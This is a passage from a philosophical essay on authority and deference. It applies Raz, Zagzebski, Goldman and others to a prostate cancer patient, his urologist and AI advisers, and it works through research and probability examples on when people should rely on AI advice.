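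The urologist easily passes this test on what the scan shows, but whether she passes it on the choice of treatment depends on how well she knows what the patient cares about. In the recordings from American veterans' hospitals, urologists' recommendations had no detectable relation to their patients' stated preferences, so quite a few of those urologists may have failed the test on treatment.

Raz adds an independence condition, because on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. A man's sister may be a better judge of whom he should marry, but that gives her no authority over his choice. The condition may apply to one cancer patient and not to another. A patient who sees the balance between sex and safety as a question about what kind of life he wants may need to answer it himself, though he is unlikely to feel the same about the dose of radiation.

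If the urologist meets all these conditions, her decision pre-empts some of the patient's reasons, which means it replaces them rather than being added to them. She already took the risk of leakage into account when she chose surgery, so if he treats that risk as a further reason against surgery, he counts it twice. Raz compares this to a court case, in which the parties cannot bring the same dispute again after the judge has ruled.

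*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates the idea with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. The ban gives members a reason to leave their toys at home. It also gives them what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A member may be right that the toys are fun, but the board was supposed to consider that, so she should no longer act on it.

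Pre-emption has limits. An exclusionary reason affects only the considerations within its scope. The patient never asked the urologist to take his daughter's wedding into account, so he can still object if the operation falls on that day. Raz also says that an authority is concerned with how people act, not with what they think, so the patient can have the operation and still believe that monitoring would have been better.

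Raz's answer to Wolff is therefore that the patient has found a better way of acting on his own reasons. Wolff could rightly reply that someone else still made the decision, but a person who had to judge everything himself would also have to check the pathologist's slides, and it is hard to see how this would give him more control over his life. Raz's view seems the better guide to delegation, as long as the urologist bases the decision on the patient's reasons.

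### Knowing better and having the right to decide

Imagine a retired professor of urology is sitting in the waiting room. She would choose a better treatment for the patient than he would, and perhaps better than his own urologist would choose. She has no right to tell him what to do, and he does nothing wrong if he ignores her, yet Raz's test appears to give her authority over him.

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me...*, objects that even if a patient would be justified in treating his doctor's instructions as pre-emptive, the doctor gains no right to rule him and he gains no duty to comply. Himma goes further and imagines someone who is never wrong about morality and always tells people to do what morality requires. They ought to do what she says, but only because it is right, not because she says it.

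Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that Raz gives reasons of the wrong kind. An anxious man might benefit from believing that his tumour is harmless, but the benefit is no evidence that it is harmless. Likewise, a man might do well to treat the professor as an authority, but that does not show that she is one. Darwall thinks genuine authority involves accountability, so the person who has it can demand compliance and others have to answer to her if they refuse. A patient who skips a check-up may be harming himself, but he does not have to answer to his urologist as a soldier answers to an officer.

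These objections have little force when the principal has chosen the delegate. The urologist is entitled to pick the treatment because the patient authorised her to, and her knowledge only helps to explain why he did. She is also more accountable to him than he is to her. The patient can then use Raz's test for a different purpose, to judge whether he has good reason to give her the power and let her keep it.

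The objections matter much more when nobody has asked the patient. Suppose a hospital finds that an AI system picks better treatments than its patients do, and starts assigning treatments without consulting them. Himma and Darwall explain why this is illegitimate however accurate the system is, even though a simple reading of the normal justification thesis might seem to allow it.

Himma has another objection, which does apply to chosen delegates. If a patient can get all the benefit of his doctor's knowledge by giving her opinion great weight, it would be imprudent to give up the final say as well. Himma points to people with cancer who check their doctors' advice against the latest research, which makes sense if the doctor is a generalist who cannot keep up with it. In most cases where they disagree, the patient should probably still follow the doctor, but he can do that by giving her advice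 great weight, without letting it replace his own judgement.

Himma allows an exception for people who cannot judge the advice competently, since they may make disastrous mistakes by second-guessing it. He is tempted to think this describes most people most of the time, but leaves the question to empirical research.

He also assumes that keeping the final say does no harm. But Arthur, the patient who torments himself over decisions, handed it over because keeping it would make him miserable.

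### Can people tell when the conditions hold?

Raz requires that people be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, so they must be able to find out whether it meets his conditions. He expects them to inquire further when more depends on the answer. Placani gives three reasons to doubt that they can find out.

One objection to Raz's test is that it supports acting as if someone were a legitimate authority, but not believing that she is one. People can do either without the other. Michael Bratman gives the example of a man who believes that a tall ladder is stable but won't rely on it until he has checked, because so much depends on it. This gap between acting and believing may be a problem for a government that claims a right to rule. It is less of a problem for the patient, who only needs good grounds for acting on the urologist's decision.

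Placani also doubts that people can compare the value of deciding well with the value of deciding for themselves. Raz concedes that the two are sometimes incommensurable, meaning that they have no common scale, and that it is then undetermined whether the person is subject to the authority. This difficulty is uncomfortable for someone choosing a delegate, but it is familiar from other choices. The patient has to choose between treatments without a common scale for years of life and a working bladder.

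Placani's most serious doubt is whether a person can check that an authority leads him to the right answer. He would need some idea of what that answer is, and he turned to the authority because he didn't have one. Raz never fully explains what he means by "right reason", so people with different values may apply the test differently. Pre-emption makes the problem worse, because a person who has stopped acting on his own reasons, and perhaps stopped thinking about them, gets few chances to notice that the authority has misjudged those reasons.

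People can judge a source without knowing the answer in their own case. A surgeon's published results for a thousand earlier patients, for example, can show how skilfully she operates, but not whether those patients should have had surgery. A patient who has surgery never learns how he would have fared with monitoring instead. When the choice depends on his values, his best evidence about her advice may be whether she asked what they were and mentioned them in her reasons.

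### Replacing one's beliefs

The patient can have an operation he thinks is a mistake, but he can't believe something he thinks is false. Himma points out that people don't directly choose their beliefs, and that nobody who has evidence that the sun is shining can simply decide to find it inconclusive. Someone who lets an expert's judgement replace her own beliefs has to stop giving weight to reasons that may still look good to her.

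Linda Zagzebski defends this demanding idea in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), which adapts Raz's theory to belief. An epistemic authority is a source in a much better position than oneself to reach the truth on some subject. A medical student can be an epistemic authority relative to her grandfather without being an expert. According to Jäger's summary of Zagzebski's view in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), someone who realises that an epistemic authority believes something should believe it too, and should replace all her earlier reasons on the question with the fact that the authority believes it.

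The main argument for this view concerns track records. Suppose a urologist and her patient each form an opinion on whether his cancer has spread beyond the prostate, which beforehand is as likely as not. In this invented example, she is right 90% of the time, and he is right 60% of the time after an evening reading medical websites. Their errors are independent. The table shows how often each combination occurs.

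| | Patient right | Patient wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Urologist right | 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% | 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% |
| Urologist wrong | 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% | 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% |

If the patient always adopts her answer, he is right 90% of the time. They disagree in 42% of cases, and in those cases she is right six times as often as he is. If he sticks to his own opinion in a random quarter of their disagreements, his accuracy falls to 82.5%, and if he does so in a random half, it falls to 75%. Any mix of the two is less accurate than copying her, unless he can tell in which disagreements she is wrong.

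### Weighing everything

Jennifer Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy defend versions of the total evidence view, on which people should treat an expert's opinion as strong evidence and weigh it with everything else they know. The patient would then reason from the table differently.

There is a 36% chance that the urologist is right and he is wrong, and a 6% chance of the reverse, so if they disagree, the chance that she is right is 0.36/0.42, or about 86%. There is a 54% chance that both are right and a 4% chance that both are wrong, so if they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.54/0.58, or about 93%.

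In both cases he ends up with the urologist's answer, as he would if he had replaced his judgement with hers. Only his confidence differs. Replacing his judgement would leave him 90% sure every time, while weighing hers against his own leaves him sometimes 86% sure and sometimes 93% sure, which averages out at 90%.

The difference can still affect what he should do. Suppose a harsh treatment does him 1 unit of good if the cancer has spread and 7 units of harm if it hasn't. It is worth having only if he is more than 87.5% sure that it has spread. The urologist believes that it has. If he replaces his judgement with hers, he always accepts the treatment, and his average gain is

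0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 7 = 0.20

If he weighs the two opinions, he accepts the treatment only when he had independently reached the same conclusion, and his average gain is

0.54 × 1 − 0.04 × 7 = 0.26

A layperson's opinion can be useful even if it is only slightly better than a coin toss. A patient who is 86% sure when his urologist is 90% sure does not "totally trust" her, in decision theorists' terms, and he would rather make this treatment decision himself.

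Jäger also worries about cases in which the expert and the layperson already agree. Suppose a patient understands why his tumour is low-risk, and then learns that his urologist thinks so too. On Zagzebski's view, he should replace his reasons with the fact that she agrees. He would keep the right belief but no longer hold it for the reasons that explain why it is true. Jäger proposes a "Socratic" alternative, in which a good authority also helps people see how much their own reasons count for or against the conclusion. A patient who learns this way would be quicker to see why a new test result matters.

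A defender of pre-emption could reply that the patient may remember and understand his old reasons as long as he doesn't count them as extra support. This seems right, but people probably remember reasons better when they still use them.

### Evidence the expert already has

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a more careful version of pre-emption, which Hexsel sets out and narrows further in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*. If a layperson gives her own evidence any weight, her confidence will differ from the expert's. But she has reason to think the expert is better at both gathering and judging the evidence. She has therefore adopted a level of confidence that she has reason to think is less accurate than the expert's, which she could have adopted instead, and that is irrational.

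Lackey objects that a layperson could give her own evidence a little weight and still end up with the expert's opinion. Hexsel replies that the layperson might reach the same opinion, but not with exactly the same confidence, and the calculation above supports this.

Lackey also suggests copying the expert except when one is sure the expert is wrong. Grundmann replies that laypeople are often sure of things that are false. Their certainty may even come from knowing too little about the subject to see the difficulties.

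Who is right about the patient depends on whether his opinion is based on anything that the urologist's is not. The calculation assumed that their mistakes were independent. But if he spent his evening reading facts that she has known for twenty years, she has already used everything behind his opinion, and used it better. His disagreement then gives him no further evidence about the tumour, and he should be 90% sure whether or not they agree. Philosophers say that her opinion "screens off" his evidence.

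Constantin and Grundmann accept that an expert's opinion does not screen off all of a layperson's own evidence. The layperson may still use evidence from outside the expert's subject, and evidence she has reason to think the expert has ignored.

An allergy shows how much such evidence can matter. Suppose the urologist prescribes an antibiotic before a biopsy and believes it is safe for this patient. Assume again, for simplicity, that the odds were even beforehand and that she is right 90% of the time, so her opinion makes the odds 9 to 1 that the drug is safe. The doubt of an ordinary layperson, who is right 60% of the time, would divide those odds by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), leaving them at 6 to 1 in favour, or 86% as before.

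But this patient remembers that the same drug once made his throat swell until he could hardly breathe, and the hospital has no record of it. If a memory like that is 30 times as likely when the drug is unsafe for him as when it is safe, the odds that the drug is safe fall from 9:1 to 9:30, or a probability of about 23%. This one fact is enough to reverse the answer of someone who knows far more about medicine than he does. In general, reversing her answer takes evidence that is more than nine times as likely if she is wrong as if she is right.

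If a patient has had a reaction to an antibiotic that his doctor doesn't know about, he should tell her before he takes the drug she prescribed. Many people who think they are allergic to an antibiotic are not, and she is better than he is at telling which reactions are dangerous. Once her opinion takes the reaction into account, he has much less reason to depart from it.

The two views therefore agree about the allergy, and the remaining disagreement is about ordinary doubts. Someone who could weigh evidence perfectly would do at least as well by weighing everything. But real people tend to give their own opinions too much weight, as the older research on advice found. For most laypeople on most technical questions, "defer unless you know something she doesn't" is probably the more accurate rule. A patient who has lived with a disease for years, or whose doctor is outside her speciality,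 has a better case for weighing. (Moral questions raise further difficulties, since it is less clear who the experts are.)

### Experts who lie

One of Lackey's objections to pre-emption is about experts who abuse their position. Her examples include an American gynaecologist who sexually assaulted patients for 30 years. Suppose such a doctor tells a worried patient that what he is doing is standard practice. Whether it is standard practice is a medical question, and he is the medical expert. If his word replaces her own reasons, it seems she must believe him.

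Hexsel replies that pre-emption applies only when someone knows what the expert really believes, and the doctor is lying. He adds that the patient can recognise that honest and abusive doctors alike would call the procedure standard, so the doctor's saying it does not help her tell which he is. She can work this out from some knowledge of people, without any medical knowledge.

This seems right, but the same reasoning applies to every doctor's reassurance. If patients took it as a reason for suspicion, they could hardly trust anyone. The patient needs some sign that something is wrong, but her sense that the examination is not normal may itself be partly a medical judgement, the kind that the doctor's opinion was supposed to replace.

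Pre-emption would therefore be safest if any serious sign of dishonesty suspended it, even a sign that a layperson needs some knowledge of the expert's subject to recognise. In *Making sense of epistemic authority*, Jarczewski (2025) also considers the danger of abusive authorities when asking what duties people might have to believe those who know better.

### Can an AI system be an epistemic authority?

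Rico Hauswald argues in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities. Lange agrees in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) that there are good reasons to think so. AI systems already give people information and advice, as human authorities do. In some fields they make fewer mistakes than human experts, and they can find patterns in data that no person could. Users often can't follow how these systems reach an answer, but most patients can't follow a radiologist's reasoning either.

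Some philosophers hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to explain its reasons, which might exclude AI systems. It seems clear to Lange that some AI systems already serve as authorities, and he takes this as a reason to reject definitions that require beliefs.

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues, to the contrary, that high accuracy alone does not oblige people to rely on an AI system's predictions, because genuine expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems do not display. But a person who makes an AI system part of her own thinking in the right way can form a "hybrid" agent with it that can be both an expert and an authority. On this view, the patient should ask whether to trust his urologist working with her software, rather than the software itself.

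The claim about abilities is harder to defend for today's AI models than it was in 2024. Understanding also may not matter much for deciding how confident to be in an answer. People rightly trust a thermometer over their own sense of temperature, even though it has no understanding. Understanding matters more when a case is unusual, or when the patient has asked the wrong question and someone needs to notice.

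The hybrid is also better than the software alone, but only if the person adds something. A doctor who overrules a very accurate system whenever she feels uneasy could lower its accuracy, just as the patient lowered his own accuracy by overruling the urologist at random. But she can add something by examining the patient, asking him what he wants and taking responsibility for the result.

### Why pre-emption is riskier with AI

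The track-record argument looks especially strong for an AI system that outperforms every human expert in its field. Lange adds that such systems don't get tired, give more consistent answers and can improve faster than people. He also suggests they work without social or economic pressures, though the companies that build and sell them have commercial interests. But he rejects pre-emption for AI because he thinks three familiar objections to pre-emption become stronger when applied to AI.

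An expert may not have considered everything a layperson knows. People usually have some idea of what a human expert might have missed. But an AI system with an impressive record can seem infallible, and since its users can't see how it works, they may assume it has already considered their own reasons. A patient with an allergy might tell a doctor about it but assume that a computer has already taken it into account.

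Lackey worries that pre-emption can trap people in communities that have taught them to trust bad authorities. Lange thinks AI could make such traps harder to notice, because algorithms can control what else people see. He adds that AI systems show few of the signs people use to recognise a poor expert, such as hesitation or a visible mistake in reasoning.

The other objection is that people who give up their own reasons may get none in return. A human expert can usually explain her reasoning, and another expert can reconstruct much of it. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with a diagnosis from a system that gives no reasons has less to work with, and will find it harder to notice a mistake or learn from the case.

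Lange's points about missing reasons and missing hesitation apply better to a program that labels scans than to a current chatbot, which can explain its answers at length and often adds warnings. But explanations may help users less than one would hope. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot gave a short explanation with each wrong answer, and most people who opened the chat still followed the wrong answer.

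### Four grounds for withholding deference

Lange proposes that people should normally defer to an AI system that has earned the status of an authority, but withhold or reconsider their deference on any of four grounds. The table applies these grounds to a patient using such a system to help choose a treatment.

| Ground | Example | What the patient needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The question is outside the field in which the system has proved itself | A program for reading scans also recommends a treatment | What its developers tested it on |
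| The system shows bias or keeps making mistakes | It underestimates tumours in men of his ethnic group | How it has done with many other patients |
| A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees | His urologist recommends monitoring | How reliable each of them is |
| He has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider | He has an allergy that is not in his records | What information the system used |

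Lange presents this as a total evidence view, in which the system's answer is one reason among others. In practice it is closer to Constantin and Grundmann's version of pre-emption. Suppose the patient merely disagrees with the system, his own opinion is right 60% of the time, and none of the four grounds applies. Under Lange's rule, he should defer, but the rule doesn't specify how his own opinion should affect his confidence. This may be a good thing, since a short list of exceptions is easier to use than a calculation.

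But patients probably cannot use all of it. A patient needs to know the system's field to recognise that a question is outside it. A hospital can find out the field of a program that reads scans, but a general chatbot will answer questions on almost anything, and nobody has tested it on most of them.

Bias and repeated mistakes are even harder for a patient to detect, because he sees the system's answer only in his own case and may never learn whether it was right. Hospitals and regulators can compare thousands of cases, so they are much better placed to check for these problems and tell patients what they find.

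The patient can easily find out whether another source disagrees by asking one, but it is harder to tell whether that source is comparably reliable. If the system really is better than his urologist, her disagreement may not be enough to stop him deferring to it, though it is a good reason to ask her why she disagrees. Agreement can also mislead him, for example if he asks two chatbots trained on much the same material.

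Lange accepts that few current systems easily meet his standard for an authority. They would need sustained accuracy in their field, regular reliability checks, and some way for users to detect when one of the four grounds applies. He thinks specialised medical imaging systems come closest, when they have gone through rigorous clinical trials and doctors have a procedure for questioning odd results.

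The patient can help most with the last ground, evidence the system lacked. He knows things about his body and his life that are in no record, and with a chatbot he can type them in and see whether the answer changes. But he can supply only what he realises is relevant. He will probably mention an allergy, but unless somebody asks, he may not think to mention that his mother had breast cancer, which can point to an inherited risk of aggressive prostate cancer.

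## Choosing a delegate and checking its work

A patient who wants to leave his treatment to a good urologist first has to find one, and it can seem that only another urologist could tell him who is good. Socrates raises the same problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The patient also has to decide how closely to check what the urologist tells him, and checking seems to take knowledge he lacks.

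### Why people can't check everything

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a talented person might learn enough to judge any one expert's claims, as a patient might by studying medicine, but never enough to judge every expert's. Even experts can't judge everything for themselves within their own fields. Hardwig describes a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

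A patient who suspects that his doctor is incompetent would generally need a doctor's knowledge to find out. He can ask other doctors about her, but then he is relying on them. He can raise objections, but she is better placed to judge them, so he may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still looks right to him. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. He makes an exception for signs that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues, which can give a layperson a good reason not to defer.

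Hardwig later called this kind of trust at least partly blind. Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that it need not be blind. A patient who can't follow his doctor's reasoning may still have grounds for thinking it better than that of a doctor who disagrees with her. Goldman considers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, their credentials, their interests, their track records, and how far other experts agree with them.

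### Judging an expert from outside

Laypeople can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because they can't tell whether its premises are true, but they can watch how two experts respond to each other. If a surgeon can answer every point a radiotherapist makes, and the radiotherapist can't answer the surgeon's, Goldman thinks the patient has some reason to believe that the surgeon knows more. Goldman is warier of quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can give those too. A chatbot's fluency is also weak evidence, because it can produce a fluent reply to any objection whether or not it is right. A patient may learn more by showing the chatbot's argument to his urologist and seeing whether she can rebut it.

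Credentials let a patient rely on the judgment of experts he never meets, because examiners certify a urologist only after she shows she knows the accepted facts and methods. AI systems can pass medical exams too, but passing is weaker evidence of their competence. A doctor who passes has usually also spent years with patients and learned much that the exam doesn't cover. An AI system with the same score may lack some ability that every junior doctor has.

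Interests are often easier for a layperson to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the analyses with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may also have picked drugs they already expected to do well. A patient can ask whether his surgeon earns more by operating. An AI system's developer has a financial interest too, but users can't easily see whether it has affected an answer. A bias that everyone in a field shares is even harder to detect, because other experts will agree with the biased judgment.

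Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. A layperson can sometimes check an expert's answers without being able to work them out, because some become obvious later. Few people can work out when an eclipse will reach Santa Fe, but on the day anyone there can see whether the astronomer was right. A patient can often tell whether a medicine has worked, at least if he knows how quickly people recover without it. Once some experts have proved themselves this way, laypeople have more reason to trust what they say about their students and colleagues.

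A track record is easier to build for an AI system than for a doctor. A hospital can run a program on ten thousand old scans whose outcomes it knows, but it could hardly ask a radiologist to read that many. However, the record covers only the version the hospital tested, and the developer may replace that version within months.

### When a second opinion adds nothing

The number of people who agree with an expert can be a poor guide to whether the expert is right. In Goldman's counterexample, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so even a thousand of them agreeing with him doesn't make him more likely to be right.

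Take again the urologist who is right 90% of the time about whether a cancer has spread, so that the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of her answer. If a second doctor agrees with her, Bayes' rule tells the patient to multiply those odds by

P(second doctor agrees | urologist is right) / P(second doctor agrees | urologist is wrong)

The table works this out for four kinds of second doctor, with invented numbers.

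| Second doctor | Agrees if urologist is right | Agrees if urologist is wrong | Odds after agreeing | Chance that urologist is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats her opinion | 100% | 100% | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Repeats it 80% of the time, at random | 80% | 80% | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Reads her report and catches half her mistakes | 100% | 50% | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| Reads the scan independently and is right 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 81 to 1 | 99% |

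A doctor who starts from a urologist's opinion still adds something if he reads the report himself, because he would have been less likely to agree if she had been wrong. If he only copies her opinion, even imperfectly, he adds nothing. So a patient who brings a chatbot's answer to his urologist should ask whether she formed her own opinion before or after consulting a chatbot.

Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general. It may fail when the copier chose carefully whom to copy. If a hospital tried five programs for reading scans and now adopts all the best one's readings, the hospital's agreement with that program is some evidence that the program is good. The calculation above misses this because it treats the first expert's reliability as known.

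### Picking an adviser for its reasons

Skill is not enough when a decision depends on the patient's values, so he also has to consider an adviser's reasons.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied whether people choose AI advisers for their conclusions or their reasons. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a work presentation. For each dilemma, participants read replies from three AI advisers and picked the adviser they would rather ask. The table shows what someone who valued caring for others above achievement would have seen.

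| Adviser | Advice | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Shares her values and the decision they favour | Go, because being there shows you care | 31% |
| Shares only the decision | Go, because it will help your reputation | 29% |
| Shares only her values | Stay at home, because you can't sustain a friendship if you overextend yourself | 40% |

This result may not show that people care more about reasons than conclusions. When two advisers recommended the same option, it made no clear difference whether the reasons matched the participant's values. The most popular adviser was the only one to recommend the other option, so participants may have wanted to hear the other side, put in terms they cared about. Park and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. They inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some people may already have agreed with the most popular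 adviser.

The third adviser lost its lead when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as responding to a hostile public comment or screening job applicants. Participants turned down all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult and 38% of choices about whom to let act for them in the same situations. The distinction is sensible because people can ignore advice more easily than they can undo an action. The study measured only whom people would pick, not whether they followed the advice or benefited from it.

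### Two ratios

Once someone has picked an adviser, the result depends on whether they can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Appropriate reliance means following the adviser when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, as far as they could tell the difference. Counting how often people's answers match the advice isn't enough to measure this, as with Shaw and Nave's puzzles, because people might have given the same answers anyway.

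Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to answer a question, show them the AI's advice, and let them answer again. They set aside the cases in which the first answer matched the advice and calculate two ratios from the rest. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

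Suppose a doctor and an AI system diagnose the same 100 patients, and the doctor then sees the AI's diagnoses and can change her own.

| First diagnosis | Patients | Right after she sees the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 24 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | 3 |
| Neither right | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 77 |

Her relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 80%, and her relative self-reliance is 3/10, or 30%. With the AI's help she gets 77 diagnoses right, compared with 60 on her own. But the AI alone would have got 80 right, so her checking made the result slightly worse. If she could always tell which of them was right, she would get 90.

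### When checking beats the AI alone

Let B be the number of cases both get right, C the number only the AI gets right, and I the number only the doctor gets right. Let r be her relative AI reliance and s her relative self-reliance. If she never changes her answer when the AI agrees with her, then

doctor with AI = B + rC + sI

AI alone = B + C

She improves on the AI when the first total is larger, which means that

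sI > (1 − r)C

The left side is the number of AI mistakes she prevents, and the right side is the number of good corrections she rejects. In the example, she prevents 0.3 × 10 = 3 mistakes and rejects 0.2 × 30 = 6 corrections. To break even, she would have to keep six of her ten right answers instead of three, or accept 27 of the 30 corrections instead of 24.

This gets harder as AI systems improve. Suppose a newer system is right about 95 of the patients, and the doctor is right about two of the five it gets wrong. She still gets 60 right on her own, so only the AI is right about 37 patients. Even if she kept her own answer for the two patients only she got right, she would have to accept at least 36 of the AI's 37 corrections to be more accurate than the system. Some laws require a person to review an AI system's decisions, but the review makes those decisions more accurate only if the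 reviewer can distinguish the system's errors from their own this reliably.

Schemmer and colleagues accept that if an AI's mistakes follow no pattern that a person could detect, the person should follow whichever of the two is better on average. Yet they count reliance as appropriate only when the person and the AI together do better than either alone. This seems too strict, since a doctor who follows a better system because she can't spot its mistakes is doing the best she can. Researchers have not settled on a definition of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes three main ways of measuring it and notes that there is little research on whether they are valid.

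Counting right answers also treats all mistakes alike. If the three patients the doctor rescued had cancers the AI missed, and the six corrections she rejected would only have saved people a needless scan, her 77 may be a better result than the AI's 80.

### What doctors do with AI advice

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger recent experiments. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three forms. The ranges in the table cover diagnoses that came with right and with wrong explanations.

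| Form of advice | AI alone right | Gain over radiologists without AI | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% (top of the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

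Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors catch the AI's mistakes. The reasoning clearly worked better than the list, which may have led radiologists to assume the right answer was on it. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation.

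They also had better advice to begin with. The benefit of the reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was right. It was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases in which all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong, though this excluded many of the cases where advice mattered most.

GPT-4 alone did better than any of the groups. The radiologists who saw its reasoning rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses, so they must often have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. The two ratios would not show this problem, because they leave out cases that both the doctor and the AI get wrong at first.

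Doctors can also do worse by ignoring good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work on written cases with or without an AI model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the AI and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with it missed most of the possible gain.

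The opposite mistake can have a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

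The radiologists had some reason to trust the system. A system that is wrong 30% of the time would get ten mammograms in a row right less than 3% of the time, so they had good evidence that this one was more accurate than it turned out to be. Still, many of them must have given up a correct answer for the system's wrong one.

Doctors may behave differently in a real clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which doctors had used the chatbot's assessments, and did little better than chance. This suggests the doctors weren't copying the assessments, at least not in a way that changed their notes. But the notes would also look alike if doctors did copy and the chatbot mostly wrote what they would have written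 themselves.

### Do explanations help?

Explanations seem to be better at getting people to accept good advice than at helping them reject bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and made half of the AI's advice wrong. Some participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. The highlights raised the share of mistakes that people corrected after good advice from 29.6% to 38.9%. After bad advice, people kept 71.9% of their right answers without highlights and 69.5% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

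Newer research has found similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). Examples may even do some harm. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples were more likely to switch to right advice than people who saw other explanations, but less likely to resist wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

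If the AI is much better than its user, a safeguard that mostly makes people accept more advice may improve the results without making them better at checking it. An explanation should help with checking when it points to something the user can verify, such as a shadow at a particular place on a scan. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more as advice becomes harder to check.

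### Saying when the AI is unsure

Stated uncertainty is more promising in principle, because it can direct a person's attention to the cases that need it. Suppose the AI marks 20 of its diagnoses of the doctor's 100 patients as doubtful. These include eight of the ten that only the doctor gets right, four that only the AI gets right, four that both get right and four that neither does. If she follows the AI on the other 80 patients and uses her own judgement on the doubtful 20, she gets 72 and 12 right, respectively. Her total is 84, compared with 80 for the AI alone, although she is no better at diagnosis than before.

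This works only if the AI is wrong more often when it reports low confidence. A system that reports the same confidence in every case doesn't help her, and one that flags the wrong cases would lead her to overrule it where it is most reliable. The experimental evidence is thin. Schemmer and colleagues list a 2021 study in which ordinary explanations worsened people's reliance on AI, but explanations that varied with the AI's confidence improved it.

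### Answering before seeing the advice

A doctor who writes down her diagnosis before seeing the AI's reaches it independently. Schemmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that answering first can reduce over-reliance. But they also suspect that answering first made participants in their experiment stick to their initial answers, which would help explain why they corrected so few of their mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses, but suggestions made little difference once the doctors had formed a view.

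Answering first therefore probably raises relative self-reliance and lowers relative AI reliance. By the inequality above, answering first is worthwhile when the doctor is right in many of the cases the AI gets wrong, but not when the AI is far better than she is, unless the aim is to keep her in practice or find out how good she is without it.

### Spot checks

Someone can check a random sample of answers thoroughly instead of checking every answer a little. This applies Goldman's point about track records, and it works even for people who can't spot mistakes themselves, as long as they can wait for the outcome or pay an independent expert. Trials of safeguards have mostly tested what people see alongside the advice, so the case for spot checks is based mainly on arithmetic rather than trial results.

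If a system is wrong 10% of the time, the chance of finding no mistakes in 30 random checks is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. So 30 clean checks are fairly good evidence that its error rate is below 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean checks, which a hospital can do but a single patient can't.

A spot check helps patients outside the sample only if it leads someone to fix or replace the system. The sample also has to be random. If doctors check only the answers that look odd, they will miss the plausible mistakes, which they are most likely to follow. Checkers should work without seeing the system's answer, because a radiologist who has seen it may simply repeat it.

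## Taking moral conclusions on trust

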